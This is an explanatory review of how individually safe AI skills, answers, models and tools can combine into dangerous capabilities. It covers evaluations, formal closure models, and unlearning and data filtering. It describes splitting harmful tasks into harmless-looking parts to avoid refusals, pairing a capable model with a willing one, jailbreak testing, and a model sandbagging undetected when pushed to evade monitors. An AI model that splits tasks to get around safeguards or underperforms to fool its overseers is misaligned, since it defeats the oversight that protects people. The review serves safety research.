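# Dangerous AI capabilities from combinations of individually safe skills

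## Skills, hazardous capabilities and how models are tested for them

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Many of these tests examine one skill, one request or one model at a time. A system can pass all of them and still contribute to serious harm when a person or another program combines skills, responses or models. Similarly, a household can safely use cleaning products that contain either bleach or ammonia, but mixing the two releases chloramine, a toxic gas that causes chest pain and shortness of breath, according to the Georgia Department of Public Health's *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations*. A laboratory that tested each product separately could correctly pass both and still miss this danger.

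A similar question for AI is whether a system is safe if every one of its skills passes a safety test. The label on a bleach bottle can list the few products that shouldn't be mixed with it. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, which has far more skills than a home has cleaning products and uses several of them in almost every answer.

### Skills and dual use

A skill is something a model can do reliably across many tasks, such as summarising, writing code or planning. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn their skills from very large amounts of text and from further training, rather than having programmers write them in. Most real tasks require more than one skill. *Skill-Mix* (2023) tests whether models can combine skills by asking them to write a few sentences on a set topic that display several language skills. One example asks for three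 sentences about duelling that contain a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is usually true) and a piece of everyday physics. Testers make the task harder by requiring more skills, and larger models can generally combine more of them.

Most skills serve good and bad ends equally well, a property known as dual use. Code is the standard example. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that systems that write working software also help people create malware, and that a system that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. To eliminate the danger by removing the skills, a developer would have to remove coding and summarising, which are a large part of what people use these systems for.

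### What counts as a hazardous capability

A hazardous capability is the ability to cause serious harm or to help substantially in causing it. For example, breaking into a company's network without help is a hazardous capability that draws on several skills, including coding, understanding networks, planning and recovering from failed attempts.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and sets its critical level at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to follow one of them. If the set is minimal, a model that lacks any one of these capabilities can't follow that path. So when a set contains several capabilities, none is enough alone, and a finding about one does little to establish whether the model has the others.

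Google DeepMind's list of misuse risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has nearly the same list. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess those dangers under the code, as well as loss of control, meaning a system that operates outside anyone's control.

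The evidence varies considerably by domain. In cyber security, Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition, and that criminals and state-associated groups already use these systems. The evidence in biology is more indirect. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but documented use of it for manipulation is not yet widespread.

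### "Cannot" and "will not"

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it agrees to do. A model that fails to produce a harmful result may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but refuse because its developer trained it to turn such requests down. Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, which is anything that stops a capable model from helping with harm. Other safeguards include filters, monitoring and limits on access.

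*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, compares the model to a robber and the harm to the theft of a diamond. One might be confident the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), does not steal (trustworthiness), or is in jail (control, meaning the restrictions a developer puts around a model). The guide predicts that as systems grow more powerful, developers will rely first on inability, then on control, and then on trustworthiness. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also treats inability arguments as temporary, since future systems will probably pass whatever threshold the argument depends on.

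When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cyber security. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer cannot defend releasing such a model by arguing that it lacks dangerous capabilities, so the defence has to rest on safeguards.

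Astra was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into a simulated network, but it also refused more requests in a separate test, so neither result alone shows which model is safer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ability with the cyber safeguards switched off. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI notes that these results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. OpenAI measured refusal using jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

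Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found a similar separation across twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology. They measured what hazardous knowledge a model disclosed in multiple-choice questions, how well it resisted persistent pressure, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. The correlations between these measures were only about 0.33 to 0.56, and models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance. The AI judge gave scores about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so the study is better evidence for how models rank than for their absolute level of risk. Its definition of dangerous capability is also wider than the one above, because it counts getting past a model's refusals as part of the capability.

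Composition, the joint use of several skills, answers, tools or models to produce one result, weakens both kinds of assurance, in different ways. A finding that a model is unable to do something holds only under the conditions of the test. If the model later gets a new tool, or works with a second model or a knowledgeable person, these may supply the ability it lacked, and the original finding, though correct, no longer applies.

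Refusal also fails when whoever splits the task (the combiner) sends the model only parts that look harmless. A model refuses when a request looks harmful, so it has no grounds to refuse these parts, and the combiner doesn't have to break its safeguards.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed both effects in one experiment. It used 300 tasks, each asking for a working program with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models, succeeded in none of them, and the weaker Llama 2 70B succeeded in about 3% at best. Together they succeeded in 43%. When working alone, the Claude models nearly always refused, while most of the weaker models nearly always answered but often could not write code that met the request. GPT-4 graded the results in place of security experts, so the exact percentages are uncertain,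 but the jump from 3% to 43% is large enough to remain even with considerable grading error. Both models are long out of date, but the argument does not depend on their age. It also poses a problem for the forecast in *Safety Cases*. If developers come to rely on models that can do harm but will not, a model that behaves perfectly can still do the hard part of someone else's harmful task.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

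A component test examines one skill, request, tool or model alone. An end-to-end test checks whether the whole harmful result can be achieved, or a safe stand-in for it, such as an attack on a simulated company network.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security tasks, ran tests of both kinds on the same two OpenAI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

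| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Full attack workflows | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the maximum on two of the three kinds of single task, but it completed full attacks only about a quarter of the time. Its successor had little room to improve on those scores, yet it more than doubled the rate of complete attacks. Single-task and full-attack results are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and a longer task offers more places to go wrong. Still, anyone who followed only the single-task scores would have overrated the older model and then missed most of the change. Averages also understate what a patient attacker could do, since an attacker who can retry may need only one success. Irregular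 found that Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 long scenarios.

A test of either kind is only as good as its elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Testers can give the model more computing time per answer, better prompts, tools, extra training on the task (fine-tuning), or scaffolding (additional software built around the model to help it work). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU code must match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers. This is hard to do fully. *Safety Cases* acknowledges that testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task, so they can at most argue that they came close enough to what bad actors would achieve. Because scaffolding and tools are themselves combined with the model,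 weak elicitation is partly the same problem as failing to test combinations.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without the monitors catching it. This does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it does make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability.

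Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI system than with what they already had. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual way to measure it, which is to compare a group that works with the AI to one that works with a baseline such as the internet alone. A trial that allows participants only one model measures the uplift from that model alone, and can miss what they would achieve if they also had a second.

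### Who can use a model, and what the model can reach

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Companies often keep such models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and change the safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it, and Bengio and colleagues note that its safeguards are easier to remove and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring. The safety of an open-weight model therefore rests mainly on what it cannot do, because its refusals offer little protection. The safety of a frontier model behind a company's safeguards increasingly rests on what it will not do. A person with access to both can use the frontier model for tasks beyond the open-weight model's ability, and the open-weight model for tasks the frontier model refuses.

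An agent is a model that acts in several steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, whose text a person must put to use, an agent can run the code it has written, read the error message and try again. It can therefore combine skills without a person choosing the steps or joining the results.

### Five places where combination happens

The parts can come together in five places, and each leaves a different gap in the tests.

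1. Inside one model. Skills that a model learned separately can work together without any training on the combination. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a small model two forms of argument, never both in the same training example, and with one training method the model could then use both in a single short text with high accuracy.

2. Across questions to one model. Someone asks several questions, in one conversation or many, and assembles the answers. Bengio and colleagues find that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by breaking requests into smaller steps. OpenAI has worked on safeguards that take in context from more than one conversation, which a check on single requests would miss.

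3. Across models, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where one model had the ability and the other the willingness. Here no single developer sees the whole task.

4. Across tools and agents. An agent may take a series of steps that are each acceptable, or several agents may each do a share. Jin and colleagues cite OpenAgentSafety, a test of agents with real tools, for the finding that individually safe steps compounded into unsafe outcomes. They leave long-running agents and groups of agents outside the scope of their own measurements.

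5. Between a model and a person. The person may bring laboratory practice, access to a building or the judgement to tell a right answer from a wrong one. What the model adds depends on who is asking: Jones and colleagues point out that an adversary who could already produce the harmful result alone gains nothing from combining models. A beginner may gain little too, if the missing piece is something no model can hand over, and Bengio and colleagues judge it still hard to assess how far material barriers hold back people who seek biological or chemical weapons.

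## Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

Even if neither skill A nor skill B can cause a harm alone, a system with both skills might. Some properties do carry over from parts to wholes. A cake made from nut-free ingredients contains no nuts, because baking does not create them. But mixing bleach and ammonia creates chloramine, which neither contains. People who rely on component tests therefore implicitly assume that combining skills creates nothing harmful that each skill lacked. These tests cannot support that assumption, because testers run them before the skills are combined.

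### Capabilities, rules and closures

Cosimo Spera (2026) models the problem mathematically in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. In this model, a capability is any function a system can perform, harmless or not, whether a model, a tool, an outside service or a person supplies it. Each capability is represented by a point, and a system either has the capability or lacks it. Rules of the form "these together enable that" connect the points, and a rule takes effect once the system has everything the rule requires.

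The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. Computing it means adding the results of every rule that fires, then repeating with the enlarged set until a round adds nothing new. Spera gives the example of a program that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two of twelve capabilities, understanding the traveller's request and looking up their profile. Understanding the request unlocks a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the profile together then unlock a price comparison. Three more rounds add the bookings, the itinerary and various extras, until the program has all twelve.

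Defining safety requires marking some points as forbidden. A starting set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden point, and the safe region is the collection of all safe starting sets. The inference from parts to whole is then the exact claim that if A and B are both in the safe region, so is their union, the set of all points in either.

An example with three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, is enough to refute the claim that safe parts guarantee a safe whole. In this example, f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u1 and u2 together enable f. A system with only u1 or only u2 is therefore safe, but combining two such systems can produce one that reaches f.

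| Starting set | Everything it can reach | Points reached | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 0 | yes |
| u1 | u1 | 1 | yes |
| u2 | u2 | 1 | yes |
| u1 and u2 | u1, u2 and f | 3 | no |

Separate tests of u1 and u2 both correctly show no route to f, so better tests of either one alone would not help. This is the smallest possible example, because the failure requires two distinct safe points and a third point that they produce together.

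Spera calls this the first formal proof of the result for AI capabilities, but acknowledges that the mathematics is old and deliberately simple. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), shows that the model is equivalent to a list of plain if-then statements in a logic that database researchers have studied for decades.

### Joint rules and minimal unsafe sets

Two safe sets of capabilities, A and B, can combine into an unsafe one only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, each capability a system reached would trace back through a chain of single steps to one capability in the starting set. If the starting set were the union of A and B, that capability would come from A or B, and that set could have reached the same result alone. The union of two safe sets would therefore always be safe. When a rule has two preconditions, A can supply one and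 B the other, as the two models did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

In the model, every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe, because removing capabilities cannot trigger a rule. A tester who finds a whole system safe has therefore cleared every smaller selection of its capabilities. Testing the capabilities one by one does not show that any combination of them is safe.

The result that any subset of a safe set is also safe assumes that danger comes only from the presence of components. Safeguards do not fit this assumption because removing one can create danger. For example, an agent that can run code may be safe inside a sealed test environment but unsafe without it. The result therefore holds for lists of abilities, but not for lists of components that include safeguards.

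The model also assumes that a system never loses a capability during a task. *Safety as Computation* (Spera, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. Some real systems take capabilities away. If a platform switches off internet access whenever an agent opens a private file, the agent never has access to both at once, and a model that leaves out this restriction would wrongly class the system as unsafe.

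A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its points is removed. In the three-point example, u1 and u2 form one, and the forbidden point f forms another by itself. Every unsafe set contains at least one minimal unsafe set, which can be found by discarding points for as long as the remainder stays unsafe. With a complete list of these sets, one could check a group of agents by pooling their capabilities and seeing whether the pool contains any set on the list. Spera proves that this check gives the right answer for any number of agents.

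### Claims that fail on small examples

Several of the paper's further results are wrong, and the examples already given are enough to show it.

The table above contradicts Spera's claim that gains in capability show diminishing returns, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The claim would be reassuring if it were true, because a combination could never add more than the sum of what its parts add separately. In the table, u1 and u2 each add one point alone but three together, because u2 adds two points once u1 is present. The Paris example contradicts the claim by a wider margin. Understanding the request reaches four points alone, the profile reaches only itself, and together they reach twelve.

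The proof wrongly treats the number of points in a closure as a rank function, which by definition has diminishing returns. When a joint rule is present, this number is not a rank function. The claim also contradicts the paper's main theorem. If two safe sets each already contain everything they can reach, diminishing returns would mean that their union can reach only points already in one set or the other, so it could not reach f.

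A guarantee about choosing capabilities therefore also fails. Spera concludes that always picking the capability with the largest immediate gain will achieve at least 63% of the best possible total. But suppose each capability is worth one point, u1 and u2 jointly unlock ten more, and two other capabilities each unlock one more without help. Someone who picks two capabilities by immediate gain takes the other pair and gets four points, when u1 and u2 would have given twelve. An evaluator who ranked capabilities by what each adds alone would make the same mistake and put u1 and u2, the most powerful pair, at the bottom.

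The paper's main practical proposal, an audit of what a system could safely acquire next, has a related fault. One of the audit's lists contains each capability that is the only missing precondition of some rule, and Spera claims in a lemma that every safe acquisition begins with something on that list. In the three-point example, a system that starts with nothing lacks both preconditions of the only rule, so the list is empty, yet the system can safely acquire u1 or u2. The lemma is therefore false, and Spera's proof that the audit is complete depends on it.

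The audit gives little warning of danger. If a harm requires three capabilities and the system has one, the audit lists neither of the other two. Once the system acquires a second, the third would complete a rule, but the audit still leaves it out because the definition includes only additions that leave the system safe. A separate part of the audit ranks capabilities by how many permitted points they would add, without this filter. For a system that has u1, it lists u2 with a gain of one, even though acquiring u2 produces f.

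In principle, a simple remedy for both faults is to compute the closure of the proposed combination itself. Spera's method for doing so is sound, and its running time is proportional to the size of the rule list.

The same method can quickly check whether a given set of capabilities is a minimal unsafe set. The check computes the set's closure and confirms that it contains a forbidden point, then leaves out each member in turn and confirms that the closure no longer contains one. For a set of ten capabilities, this takes eleven quick computations. Spera claims that the problem is coNP-complete, which would place it among problems with no known fast general method. Given this check, the claim could be true only if P = NP, that is, if a vast family of apparently hard problems all had fast solutions.

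Listing every minimal unsafe set can be hard. If a harm takes twenty steps and each step has two interchangeable means, the list has more than a million entries.

The three-point proof and the facts about subsets and minimal unsafe sets do not depend on any of the faulty results. The framework is a sound way to describe the problem and to check a proposed combination against known rules, but it cannot yet reliably identify which combinations to check.

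### How common dangerous rules are, and who knows them

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of add-ons for AI agents, describes Spera's theorem as an existence proof, meaning it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

Spera offers some data on how common joint rules are in general. Of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public collections, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). An automatic procedure identified these steps in ToolBench, and Spera concedes that it may systematically over-count or under-count them. Planned checks on two more collections were not complete.

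The figure describes ordinary tool use, not danger. Joint rules also apply to mundane tasks such as booking a hotel. In *Safety as Computation*, Spera derived 34 rules from data on conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services, and 25 of them had two or more preconditions. The rule for booking a hotel had five: a list of candidate hotels, the hotel's name, the day, the number of people and the length of the stay. Spera turned this into an example of unsafe composition by declaring the completed booking forbidden.

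These numbers show that joint rules are a normal part of getting anything done with tools, not a mathematical curiosity. They don't measure what share of joint rules leads to serious harm, which will differ between domains. For add-ons, Wang and colleagues estimate that about one in five of the risks their scanner flagged in pairs of individually safe packages was real.

A harder problem is that the rules have to be supplied to the model. If the rule connecting u1 and u2 to f is missing from the list, every set without f passes, and the computation doesn't reveal the error. A certificate of safety in this framework is therefore only as reliable as the rule-writers' knowledge of how harms come about. Specialists in weapons or cyber attacks, rather than the people who test AI models, have some of that knowledge. Some of it may not exist yet because nobody has tried the combination.

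Learning rules from past records works better for hotel bookings than for dangerous capabilities. Each of Spera's 34 booking rules is based on a combination of details that appeared in at least 100 conversations. A dangerous combination that has appeared only once, or never, can't be learned this way, and waiting for 100 examples would allow the danger the rules are meant to prevent.

The model also simplifies capabilities. It treats each point as either present or absent, and a rule always fires once its preconditions are present. Real skills come in degrees, and someone or something has to combine them. An AI system that does well on single tasks can still fail at the whole task, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in Irregular's tests. So when the model classes a set as unsafe, the harm is possible in principle but may be unlikely. Spera lists rules that fire only some of the time as an open problem.

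### Earlier cases in computer security

Computer security researchers found this problem decades ago in systems that handle both secret and public information. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) showed that two systems that each protect secret information on their own can leak it when connected.

*Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, 1996) gives an example with two machines. Each machine counts the secret messages it has received or sent and, after a public stop signal, publicly outputs whether the count was odd or even. Someone who watches only one machine learns nothing about its incoming secret messages, because the machine also sends secret messages, and one more of those would flip the result.

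When the machines are connected so that each one's secret messages go to the other, a message between them raises both counts by one. If one machine then announces "odd" and the other "even", the observer can conclude that at least one secret message came from outside. Neither machine has malfunctioned, and either announcement alone would have been harmless.

A single device can fail in the same way if someone connects it to itself. The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* describes a device that scrambles a secret input with a random key, publishes the result and sends a copy of the key out through a protected channel. The device is provably secure in isolation, but if someone feeds the key back into its second secret input, it applies the key twice, which cancels the scrambling and publishes the original secret.

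This research also shows when a property of the parts carries over to the whole. Brackin and colleagues prove that if every machine has a stricter property called restrictiveness, so does the system formed by connecting them. A machine is restrictive if secret inputs make no difference to how it responds to public ones. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) found that security properties of this kind generally survive when systems run side by side or in a chain, but often fail when a later system's output feeds back into an earlier one.

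Spera's model allows a similar repair. A tester could choose at least one member of every minimal unsafe set and ban it from every part, instead of requiring only that no part can reach f alone. No combination of the parts could then contain a complete minimal unsafe set, so the whole would be safe. In the three-point example, banning u1 would be enough. For AI systems, such a ban is likely to remove a lot of usefulness, because u1 may be something like writing code, which most users want. The tester would also need the full list of minimal unsafe sets.

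Phone apps are a closer parallel to AI tools. Android grants permissions to each app separately, so malicious apps can combine theirs, as *COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues) points out. *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard case, which has the same structure as the three-point example: one app may read sensitive data but has no internet access, another has internet access but may not read the data, and the first passes the data to the second.

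Blasco and colleagues wrote rules for such combinations and searched more than 50,000 real apps. They found a large group that cooperated covertly. All contained the same third-party software kit, which had put a hidden payload into each app, and the apps coordinated to maximise the payload's effect. The search was feasible partly because an app's access to protected resources and its channels to other apps can be read from its code, whereas nobody can read a language model's skills from its parameters in that way.

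### Jailbreaks, and abilities that appear with scale

Composition differs from a jailbreak, though the two are easy to confuse because both can end with a model contributing to harm despite its safeguards. In a jailbreak, at least one response fails the developer's own standard, and an inspector could recognise the failure from that response alone. In a pure case of composition, every response is acceptable on its own. Better refusal training can fix a jailbreak, but to prevent composition it would have to make the model refuse requests that are harmless in almost every other setting.

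A person might split a task to avoid refusals and still need a jailbreak for one of the parts. A combination can also look responsible for a harmful action that depends mainly on the model's willingness to comply. Wang and colleagues kept a harmful request the same and changed only which add-ons an agent had installed. The model complied most often with no add-ons installed. They conclude that the installed add-ons determine which actions are available to an agent, while whether it takes them depends on the underlying model. A study that reports only the final harmful action cannot separate the effect of the combination from the model's willingness, so it needs a comparison run without the combination.

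When a developer trains a larger model, or trains the same one for longer, it can gain abilities its predecessor lacked. The old test results are then out of date, but repeating the same tests on the new model can reveal the change. Composition can create a dangerous ability without changing any model. Two models can become dangerous when someone connects them, even though their parameters are the same and every earlier test of each remains correct. Repeating component tests after each training run is therefore a reasonable precaution against new abilities in a single model, but it does not protect against dangers that arise from connecting models.

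Spera calls a capability "emergent" if a system can reach it only through a joint rule. Many AI researchers instead use the word for abilities that appear as models grow. The discounted holiday package in the Paris example is emergent in Spera's sense, even though no model had to grow to produce it.

Scale can still affect composition within a single model. *Skill-Mix* found that larger models can generally use more skills at once. A small model might therefore have every skill that a harmful task requires but fail because it cannot use them together, while a larger model with the same skills succeeds. In Spera's terms, both models have all the points, but the rule fires only in the larger one.

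## Can one model's ordinary skills add up to a dangerous ability?

A developer could try to make a model safe by leaving out whatever makes it dangerous, but this is practical only if the model stays useful without it. Some hazardous capabilities may depend on specific knowledge that appears in few documents and has few other uses. Others may combine ordinary skills that users want, such as coding, reasoning and planning. In Spera's model, both kinds have a minimal unsafe set, but only the first kind's set includes something most users wouldn't miss.

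### Combining skills that never appeared together in training

A model can become competent at combinations of skills that its training data never contained. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a mathematical account of how this could happen. They start from a scaling law, an observed regularity in how a model's errors shrink as developers enlarge the model and its training data. Language models learn by predicting the next word. Part of their average error, called the loss, is unavoidable because people can continue most sentences in several ways. The rest, the excess loss, reflects what the model has failed to learn. One published scaling law is:

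L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss. Making both N and D ten times larger roughly halves the loss above 1.61.

Part of a model's excess loss comes from misunderstanding text. Suppose a sentence says that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader knows that "they" means the councillors. A model that can't tell which group "they" refers to will often predict the surrounding text badly, so a model with lower excess loss should make fewer of these mistakes.

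The theory assumes that the scaling law holds, that multiple-choice questions can measure a model's understanding, and that the model's average error on those questions closely tracks its excess loss. It also assumes that each short text requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a very large pool that includes knowledge of the world. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that require that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on texts that require both.

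A low average error doesn't guarantee competence at most skills, because the errors could be concentrated on texts that need the same skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to show that if each text requires enough skills, most skills have an error rate not far above the average, whichever texts the model fails on.

The result extends to pairs of skills if texts are joined two at a time and a joined text counts as a failure when the model fails on either half. This at most doubles the error rate. If the excess loss halves, the guarantee for pairs is as strong as the earlier guarantee for single skills. Under the scaling law above, halving the excess loss takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Another increase of the same size extends the guarantee to groups of four.

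Memorisation can't explain this competence. A pool of 10,000 skills contains more than 400 trillion groups of four, far too many for a training set to cover, so a model competent at even a tenth of these groups must handle many it has never seen. *Skill-Mix* found that larger models can combine more skills, which fits the theory.

The guarantee covers most combinations of skills, so a particular dangerous combination could be an exception. It also concerns answering questions about ordinary text, which is very different from carrying out an attack with many steps. The theory counts knowledge as a skill, so a model that lacks a crucial fact lacks one of the skills it would need to combine. The theory therefore makes it plausible that a model with all the skills that make up a hazardous capability can combine them, but it does not show whether those skills are all ordinary.

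### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

The best-documented case of a dangerous ability arising from general skills is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release, largely because of its cyber abilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model much better at repairing security flaws.

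In an Anthropic experiment, the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) helps show which part of the work had improved. It reports results on ExploitBench, a later benchmark that outside researchers built from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Each model received the flawed software and the patch that fixes it. Automatic checks then tested for 16 separate abilities, from triggering the flaw to taking complete control of the engine.

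Every model could trigger flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress building the intermediate pieces of an attack. Mythos Preview combined those pieces to gain complete control for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model that Anthropic compared did this. The only other success on the public scoreboard was for 2 flaws, and it relied on proprietary software built around the model.

All the models received the same information about each flaw, so knowledge of the flaws can't explain the gap. Mythos Preview might still have known more about attack methods. That is unlikely in one case, because no public source described the technique it used. One of the benchmark's creators had discussed the same plan privately and dismissed it as too complex.

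Other results also suggest that knowledge is not the main bottleneck in cyber attacks. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) found that Amazon's model clearly outscored its predecessor on questions about security, but the extra knowledge did not appear to make it better at carrying out attacks. If hacking ability follows from general progress, other developers' models should reach levels similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, although Epoch AI, a research group, notes that this is one reason sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating.

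*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) acknowledges an opposing view that expert hacking may be harder to teach than other agent skills because records of complex attacks on real systems are scarce. Anthropic's account, published two months later, implies that a model can become a strong attacker without being trained specifically to attack.

That account doesn't show that Mythos Preview learned to hack without any security knowledge. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's training data included publicly available information from the internet, where writing about security is plentiful. The account is also the developer's own judgement. To test it, Anthropic would have to train a second model without the security material and compare the two. There is therefore good evidence that a developer can produce a dangerous hacking ability without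 aiming for it, but weaker evidence that general skills alone are enough.

### Removing knowledge after training

If a hazardous capability depends on specific knowledge, a developer can try to remove that knowledge from a trained model, a process called machine unlearning. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step by adjusting the model's parameters to make dangerous text less predictable to the model instead of more. This often damages unrelated abilities, so developers usually also train the model on material it should retain.

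Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) review these methods in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* and identify two ways removal can fail. In one, the model may still hold the knowledge in a suppressed form, and a little further training can bring it back. Several experiments have shown this, including some where the further training used harmless, unrelated text.

Alternatively, the model may have lost the knowledge but be able to rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge it kept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs security exploits from basic programming concepts. They distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge work together and which no single training example accounts for. They argue that this kind of failure can happen and give plausible examples, but they don't measure it.

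A tester who sees only that a removed ability has come back can't tell which failure occurred, but the two need different remedies. Better unlearning could remove knowledge that was only suppressed. To stop a model from rebuilding the ability, a developer would also have to remove some of the harmless parts it is built from, and Barez and colleagues warn that this can backfire. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to avoid them in the code it writes.

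### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learned something, it has no suppressed knowledge of it for anyone to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they removed documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

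Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from papers on dual-use biology. The strictest version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which classified them by content and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

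The researchers then tested the models with questions about dual-use biology that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, against 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer.

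The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge, even when researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, over 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

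O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, since the stand-in questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The filter stopped working as a safeguard when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the model the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models then answered well, as the unfiltered one did. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to read and apply a text, so a search tool could supply it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.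 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, still lists retrieval tools among the limits on what training can guarantee.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the information could read it without the model, which would limit how much the model helps. This argument is weaker for a beginner who can find a paper but can't understand or apply it.

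Research in 2026 made filtering more precise and its effects harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. In the largest models tested, this reduced medical ability about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. The equivalent factor for document filtering was about 30. Token filtering also slightly reduced ability in biology, a neighbouring subject.

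*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent on the unwanted material during training. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone to bring a billion-parameter model up to an unfiltered model's level on medical text. Both studies used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

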